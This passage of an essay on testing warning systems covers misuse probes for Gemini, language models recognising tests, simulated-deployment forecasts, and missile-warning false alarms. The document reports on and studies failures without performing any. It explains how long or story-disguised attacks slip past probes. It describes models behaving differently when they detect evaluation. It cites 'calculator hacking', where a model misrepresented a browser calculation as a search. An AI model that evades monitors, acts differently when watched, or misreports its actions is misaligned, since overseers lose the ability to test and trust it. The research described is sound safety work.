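The first two probes failed on long attacks because averaging dilutes the signal. Suppose each of the 50 tokens in a harmful request scores 8 and every other token scores −2. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 3, and the probe flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −2. Even if an attention probe gives each harmful token a thousand times the weight of an ordinary one, the 50 tokens have only about 5% of the total weight, and the score is about −1.5.

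The repaired version slides a window of ten tokens along the text, calculates the weighted average inside each window, and keeps the highest:

z = max over t of (Σ α_j × v_j) / (Σ α_j), where both sums run over the ten tokens ending at t.

In the example, a window inside the harmful request scores 8 regardless of the prompt's length. But a longer prompt has more windows, and any of them might score high by chance. This risk is greater with single tokens. One design that relied on the highest-scoring tokens missed no long attacks but raised a false alarm on 82% of harmless long prompts.

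Adding long prompts to the training data also worked, but at 22 times the training cost. The sliding window did nearly as well with only short training examples. However, the researchers chose which design to highlight after seeing the test results. They also knew beforehand that long prompts were a problem, so their success is little evidence of how the probe would handle a change that nobody expected.

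The last two columns of the table show where detection remained weak. In the multi-message attacks, the harmful purpose emerges gradually, and the training data contained just 41 examples of this kind. For the disguised attacks, another Gemini model rewrote each request as part of a story. The window helped little in detecting these, and even Gemini 2.5 Flash missed a fifth of them. Attackers can also keep changing their wording until something gets through, and Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

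A single overall score would have hidden much of this. The attention probe that missed 88% of long attacks had an overall error of 3.5%, compared with 2.6% for the version with a window, because the researchers weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts far more heavily than other errors. They also trained each design with 100 different seeds and kept the version that did best on a separate validation set. Another seed often did much better on the test data, so validation results were not a reliable way to choose the best version. D'Amour and colleagues found the same underspecification in medical models.

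Google has since deployed misuse probes based on this work in Gemini. Both research teams recommend combining a probe with a language model that checks only the cases where the probe is uncertain. Kramár and colleagues found that such a pair could make fewer errors than either part alone while sending fewer than 10% of prompts to the language model, although the margins of error were wide. But an attack that the probe confidently scores as harmless never reaches the language model. An operator can estimate how often this happens by also sending the language model a random sample of the low-scoring prompts.

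### When a model can recognise a test

Developers also test language models themselves, for example to see whether a model deceives users or breaks rules. Unlike the third pipeline, which behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing the alarm, a language model may behave differently if it can tell a test from real use. It might behave well only in the test, or behave badly there because it has concluded that the situation isn't real.

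In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the user had a genuine need, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The AUC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's other models. In 2025, Needham and colleagues had reported AUCs of up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 on transcripts in which a model used tools to carry out a task.

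The choice of transcripts affects these figures. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote the replies accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores among real conversations. Every judge, whichever company made it, rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use. A benchmark that takes its real conversations mainly from one model may therefore partly measure how well judges recognise that model's style, just as the pneumonia detector partly recognised hospitals.

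A model that can recognise a test when asked may never consider the question unprompted. Models' written reasoning gives more direct evidence, although a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of runs designed to reveal scheming. They also cite Anthropic's report that the rate of such remarks from Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training.

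Probes can look for the same distinction in a model's activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple probe could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) warns that models may easily recognise current deception tests as artificial. Evidence also suggests that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that such recognition has already influenced the results of some tests. Li and colleagues describe other experiments in which researchers altered the activations linked to recognising a test, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed.

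Most examples of serious misbehaviour by language models come from staged tests, while examples of good behaviour are easy to collect from real use. A probe trained on both to detect misbehaviour could score well by detecting that a scene is staged, and would then miss misbehaviour in real use. Its developers can check for this by testing it on staged scenes in which the model behaves well.

### Tests built from real conversations

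Testers can make a test look real by building it from real use. In 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed deleting the last reply from real conversations and having a different model write a new one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used this method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* to predict how often a new model would misbehave after release. They cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message and had the new model write the next reply, which no user saw, as in a silent trial. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers ran the same checks on real conversations with the new model and compared the rates.

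OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or 6.7. For kinds of forbidden content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for an older set of deliberately difficult prompts. OpenAI warns that error rates on those prompts do not represent average use.

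A much simpler forecast, that nothing would change from the previous model, was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the researchers had fixed their predictions before looking at the results. The simulation was closer than the "no change" forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and its average score was no better. Williams and colleagues stress that it was closer in 8 of the 11 cases in which the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It was closer in only three of the other nine. Focusing on the cases that changed is another version of the forecaster's dilemma, because nobody knows before a release which rates will change, and picking those cases afterwards guarantees that the "no change" forecast is wrong by at least a factor of 1.5.

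The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real software. Calculator hacking also provides the best evidence that the method can find problems nobody has listed, although it is only one success and the behaviour was fairly common. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated search found it when the researchers later simulated that release.

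The simulated conversations looked real to GPT-5.2, which classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 98.9% to 100% of runs from conventional tests. The model seems to have recognized the conventional tests from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. But in this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued conversations that it had begun itself. Before a release, the new model has to continue conversations that an older model began, and the change of style might be noticeable. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li and colleagues regenerated up to nine of the latest messages in each conversation, and the original model still influenced the scores.

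Privacy limits what such a test can cover. OpenAI used ChatGPT conversations only from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models, and it removed identifying information. It left out temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and, for technical reasons, any conversation with an attached file. The predictions therefore provide little evidence of how the model behaves when a company's software calls it or a user uploads a file.

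Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the estimates were still accurate enough to separate common problems from rare ones.

The method can't reliably detect rare failures. OpenAI says it can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Extrapolating from the riskiest cases, as Jones and colleagues did, might extend the method to rarer failures, but only those that the sampled conversations can provoke.

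Realistic testing becomes dangerous when a model can act as well as write, because a test on live systems could cause the damage it is meant to predict. In 2026, several tests that developers believed were isolated reached real systems outside the test environment, so anyone making a test more realistic needs to verify first that it is contained.

For coding tasks, Williams and colleagues avoided live systems by having a second language model imitate the tools' responses. They gave it a copy of the code from the time of the original task, the original responses, a database of past responses and read-only access to some services. Another model tried to tell real runs from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitator had none of these resources, the figure was 11.6%. The original responses are less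 useful when the new model does something very different from the old one.

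## Missile warning, where no real attack exists to learn from

Unlike the pipeline company, which had 35 leaks to learn from, the people who build missile warning systems have no examples of the event they fear most, a large nuclear missile attack. Satellites look for the heat of rocket engines, radars track objects in flight, and officers use the results to advise a leader who may have to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons in return. A false alarm could start a nuclear war, and a missed attack could destroy the forces meant to deter an attack. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of how the United States commands its nuclear forces, puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an attack from another continent and only minutes for some submarine-launched missiles.

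The system's sensitivity, the share of attacks it detects, can't be calculated because there are no attacks on record. The base rate of attacks is also unknown. The United States has had missile warning radars since 1960, and 66 years without an attack rule out only rates above about one in 22 years, even if the danger stayed the same throughout. The record is consistent with attacks coming once a century on average, or once in 10,000 years. If a system gives a false alarm once in ten years and would detect any attack, about 9% of its alarms are real at the first rate and 0.1% at the second.

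### The Moon in 1960 and sunlight in 1983

On 5 October 1960, the US Ballistic Missile Early Warning System indicated that several missiles had taken off from Siberia. The alarm was at level 5, which meant a 99.9% likelihood of an attack. According to the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, quoted in *Man and Machine* (Ahuja, 2013), radars in Greenland had picked up echoes from the Moon as it rose over Norway, and the system registered them as multiple objects. The engineers had designed the radars to detect objects up to 3,000 miles away and had not allowed for echoes from the Moon.

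A radar works out an object's distance from the time an echo takes to return, which is about 0.03 seconds for an object 3,000 miles away and 2.6 seconds for the Moon. If a radar sends out pulses less than 2.6 seconds apart and matches each echo to a recent pulse, it will place the Moon far too close. This may be why the Moon looked like a group of missiles.

Several facts didn't fit the alarm. A map in the war room in Colorado Springs should have shown shrinking ellipses around the targets but showed none, and the indicator of minutes to impact was blank. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for a United Nations meeting, and the deputy commander, Roy Slemon, thought an attack very unlikely while Khrushchev was there. Slemon also knew that the system had been running for only four days. The figure of 99.9%, however the designers had arrived at it, did not allow for a cause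 they hadn't thought of.

A silent trial of a month or two would probably have revealed the problem, because the Moon repeats roughly the same path across the sky every month and should have produced similar echoes. Engineers might also have found the problem on paper by asking what "more distance" would do to the radar. A simulator would have revealed it only if someone had thought to include the Moon.

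In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. The system had mistaken unusual sunbeams passing through clouds for missiles, according to *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025), an article for the think tank Chatham House. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, doubted the alarm because the United States seemed unlikely to attack with only five missiles, and because the system was new and relatively untested. He reported a malfunction instead of an attack. Like Slemon's, his reasons came from outside the satellite data, but they only made an attack less likely, and the alarm was not confirmed false until no missiles arrived.

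This fault would have been harder to find in advance than the one in 1960. The angle between the Sun, the clouds and a satellite changes with the hour and the season, and the clouds have to be in the right place. A one-month silent trial could easily have missed the fault, and a year-long trial would have had a better chance of catching it. Engineers could also have varied the angle of the Sun and the height of the clouds in a simulator, since each factor was familiar and only their combination caused the fault. Neither test would have required an attack, because both incidents were false alarms with natural causes.

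Petrov's decision was right, but it is weak evidence that people generally judge such alarms better than machines. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) reports that he later described "a funny feeling in my gut" and put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. An officer who dismissed every alarm without looking at it would also have been right in both 1960 and 1983. An enemy who knew that Soviet officers would disbelieve a small attack could have begun with five missiles.

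People also trust automated warnings that are wrong. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, operators of the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. The operators had the final decision on whether to fire, but they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radars. Horowitz and colleagues report that Army investigators found a culture of unquestioning trust in the system. The controllers of the pipeline off Huntington Beach made the opposite mistake and spent a night treating real leak alarms as false.

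### Detecting a launch and inferring an attack

Testers can check some parts of a missile warning system against real events. Countries regularly test missiles and launch satellites, and each launch produces a real heat plume and track. Wars provide more examples, such as the missiles that Houthi forces in Yemen have fired at Israel. Testing gets harder as the system goes from identifying what a rocket is doing to inferring what a government intends.

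| Claim | Real examples | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| A rocket has taken off | Many | Compare detections with known launches |
| It will land in a certain area | Many | Predict where test missiles will land |
| Hundreds of missiles are in flight | None on the scale of a nuclear war | Combine recordings of single launches |
| The missiles are part of a nuclear attack | None | Count false alarms |
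| A government is about to order a nuclear missile attack | None | Count false alarms |

Horowitz and colleagues argue that a tool to warn of a surprise nuclear attack is inherently hard to build because there is "zero actual data" on what would reliably indicate one. Analysts who write the tool's rules have to guess which signs matter, and a machine-learning system that derives the rules has no attacks to learn from. Such a system can at most flag that something is outside the normal pattern, which could still help analysts who have more data than they can read.

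An unusual pattern may also have more than one meaning. A country that moves missiles and disperses aircraft may be preparing to strike first, or it may fear an attack and be preparing to retaliate. Its leaders may not have decided what to do. Intelligence services can see the movements, but more pictures of the same missiles won't reveal what the leaders intend.

During the Cold War, the Soviet intelligence service, the KGB, developed a computer program called VRYAN to compare American and Soviet power and notify leaders when they would need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to submit information that fitted the leaders' existing belief that the United States was seeking the ability to win by striking first. The program's assessments then strengthened that belief. More reports of the same kind would not have corrected the error.

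Human analysts also lack data on real attacks. Horowitz and colleagues point out that people can use context, as Slemon did when he considered where Khrushchev was, but nobody has tested this ability on a real nuclear attack either. Their paper predates the wide use of large language models, which can draw on history and military writing without examples of the event itself, and may be able to reason about context in ways that older systems couldn't. This weakens the argument that a machine has nothing to learn from, but testers still have no real attacks to check its answers against.

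Even the false alarm rate, which testers can measure, may not hold in a crisis. Messmer considers the difference between peacetime and crisis data one of the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. In a crisis, submarines leave port, aircraft disperse and governments put forces on alert, whether or not anyone intends to attack. A system trained on peacetime data could flag all of this as abnormal at once, when leaders are most ready to believe it.

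### What simulated attacks can supply

No large-scale nuclear attack has happened, so developers who want to train a system on one have to create synthetic data. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), concludes that AI would need such data to improve warning as much as many experts hope. One interviewee stressed the need for great care in creating and validating the data. The report suggests first agreeing on standards and safeguards for it.

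Simulated attacks are useful for questions about physics and capacity. Engineers know well how rockets burn and fly, so they can combine hundreds of realistic plumes and tracks and check whether the software miscounts them. They can also cut off a radar station partway through the simulation, delay messages, and measure how long officers take to reach a decision. A system that fails under these conditions has a real weakness.

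A simulation can't show how an enemy would attack. The people who write it have to decide how many missiles to include, where they come from and what happens beforehand, and a system trained on it learns their assumptions. If they expect an attack to begin with hundreds of missiles, the system may treat a launch of five as a fault. Developers could withhold one type of simulated attack from training and test the system on it, or ask a separate team to write attacks in secret. Both methods would show whether the system can handle an attack that someone else imagined.

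A model trained on simulated attacks and real peacetime data could learn to recognise signs of simulation, such as unusually clean noise, instead of signs of an attack. Monitors of language models can similarly learn to recognise staged scenes. The missile warning model could then score perfectly in tests and still miss a real attack. Developers should also simulate peaceful days and crises that end without an attack, and check that the system raises no alarm.

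Simulated attacks can also be dangerous if they appear on the wrong screen. Hays mentions a 1979 error with a training tape at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command. In response, officials held a threat assessment conference, but they did not escalate to the next stage, a missile attack conference.

### Requiring two kinds of sensor

The United States requires two different sources to confirm an incoming ballistic missile before retaliating. Military planners call this rule dual phenomenology because the sources rely on different physical phenomena. Satellites detect the infrared radiation from a rocket's exhaust, and radars on the ground bounce radio waves off the missile. Hays writes that the satellites will probably give the first warning, and that this might be enough to wake the president.

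The rule can limit the harm from an error that nobody foresaw, because an ordinary event would have to resemble a missile in two physically different ways at about the same time and place. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a rocket's exhaust to an infrared sensor, but it doesn't produce a missile track on radar. The Moon reflects radar pulses, but it doesn't produce a hot plume over a launch site.

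Suppose that satellites and radars each wrongly report an attack on one day in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will do so on the same day about once in 2,700 years. As with two versions of a program, this estimate depends heavily on the errors being independent. A shared fault that made both report a false attack on one day in 100,000 would do so about once in 270 years, ten times as often.

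Such a fault could lie in anything the two sources have in common. If technicians load a training exercise into the computer that displays both kinds of data, officers may see a satellite detection and a radar track for the same imaginary missile. An enemy who breaks into that computer could do the same on purpose. People can also pass an error from one source to the other. For example, radar operators who hear about the satellite alarm may start to see missiles in a noisy picture, so the two teams should reach their assessments separately.

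Officers can also mistake a rocket for a weapon when both sensors are right. A rocket carrying a scientific instrument has a hot exhaust and a clear radar track. The two-sensor rule confirms that a rocket exists, but officers need other evidence, such as its destination or advance notice of the launch, to judge whether it is a weapon.

The rule makes missed attacks more likely. If each kind of sensor would detect 95% of attacks, and their misses are independent, both would detect only about 90%. Gaps in coverage make this worse. Hays notes that the United States has closed south-facing radars in Texas and Georgia, which left it more exposed to missiles from that direction. Cruise missiles and bombers are also a problem for the rule because they have much weaker infrared signatures than ballistic missiles and don't follow predictable paths. Richter and Tom (2026) explain this in *Experts Indicate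 Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, their Jamestown Foundation study of China's warning system.

How much confirmation a country should demand depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, F the loss from responding to a false alarm and M the loss from failing to respond to a real one. Responding has the lower expected loss only if

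p > F / (F + M).

If the losses are equal, the threshold is 50%, which matches Petrov's estimate. If the loss from a false alarm is 99 times the loss from a missed attack, the threshold is 99%. Nobody can measure these losses, but the formula helps explain why countries differ. Horowitz and colleagues argue that a country confident it could retaliate after an attack has less to lose by waiting, so it should be less willing to risk a false alarm. They report that Chinese officials, who fear that a surprise attack could destroy their nuclear forces, worry more about missing an attack.

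### Whether AI would make warnings more reliable

Supporters of AI in missile warning mostly want it to combine data and leave the decision to people. Shaw and colleagues interviewed 32 experts on nuclear security and technology, who often said that more sensors and better data fusion could make warnings more reliable. A clearer picture could reduce false alarms and give leaders more time to avoid escalation. Their report describes a range of views rather than a consensus. Messmer, who emphasises the dangers, agrees that extra decision time could greatly reduce the risk of accidental escalation.

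Austin Long, a nuclear policy researcher at MIT, argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that AI could compare new sensor readings with records of earlier launches and assess a possible attack faster. US warning systems already automate much of their processing of infrared and radar data. Long expects the added risk of a false alarm to be modest compared with the risk in the existing system.

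It is reasonable to compare AI with the existing system rather than with perfection. The argument is strongest for recognising launches, because testers can check the software against real ones. But Long also suggests adding intelligence about an enemy's readiness and patrols. That information helps in judging the enemy's intentions, and testers have no real attacks to check those judgments against, so combining it with sensor data could make the system harder to test. Other participants in the discussion warned that using AI to combine data from warning sensors might increase the risk of an accidental error.

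Fusion can also undo the protection of the two-sensor rule. One way to combine sensors is to calculate how many times more likely each reading is during an attack than otherwise, then multiply the results. Suppose the satellite software arrives at a factor of 1,000,000 because its designers didn't allow for sunlight on clouds. The radar sees nothing, which is 100 times less likely during an attack. The combined factor is

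1,000,000 × 1/100 = 10,000,

which is still strong evidence for an attack. Under the two-sensor rule, the empty radar screen would have prevented confirmation. Engineers could limit how much any one sensor can contribute, but they would give up some of the speed and sensitivity that make fusion attractive.

Chinese military researchers have published several methods for fusing data from different sensors into a single verdict. Richter and Tom are concerned that such a verdict can make it hard to trace a detection back to its source, and that officers short of time may rely on it instead of checking whether two separate systems agree. They think China probably lacks a firm rule requiring that check, but acknowledge that the secrecy around its system makes this hard to judge. They would see it as a sign of such a rule if China assessed the data from each kind of sensor separately or used the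 fused verdict only as advice.

Shaw and colleagues suggest having several distinct AI models vote, so that one model's error doesn't cause a false warning. But models that receive the same infrared images could all mistake sunlight on clouds for missiles, so voting doesn't replace the need for a second kind of sensor.

Critics also worry about how people will respond to the machine, a danger that remains even when a person is in charge of the decision. In flight simulator experiments that Horowitz and colleagues cite, people using a very good but imperfect automated system missed problems it didn't point out, and followed it even when their training suggested the plane might be at risk. Messmer adds that officers may have neither the time nor the information to challenge a neural network whose reasoning they can't follow.

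The wording on the screen may also affect how much officers trust a warning. In 1983, Petrov's screen flashed "launch" and "missile strike", although the satellites had detected only light. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that "flash" would have been more accurate and less likely to encourage undue trust. But officers would then have only minutes to work out for themselves what the flash meant.

Formal certification is supposed to ensure that US warning satellites work exactly as intended, even in a crisis. Hays asks how officers should weigh data from newer satellite networks that lack this certification, and how anyone can guarantee safety when AI helps combine the data. Hays also warns that automation could speed up decisions so much that officers act before a second sensor confirms the first.

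The Federation of American Scientists proposes a tailored testing programme for each nuclear use of AI. It would cover false alarms, deliberate manipulation, changes in the model's performance over time, and how well people and software work together under realistic conditions. For example, testers could use a training network isolated from the live one to show officers a fused verdict of "attack" while the radar screen is empty, then count how many notice the disagreement before reporting to their commander.
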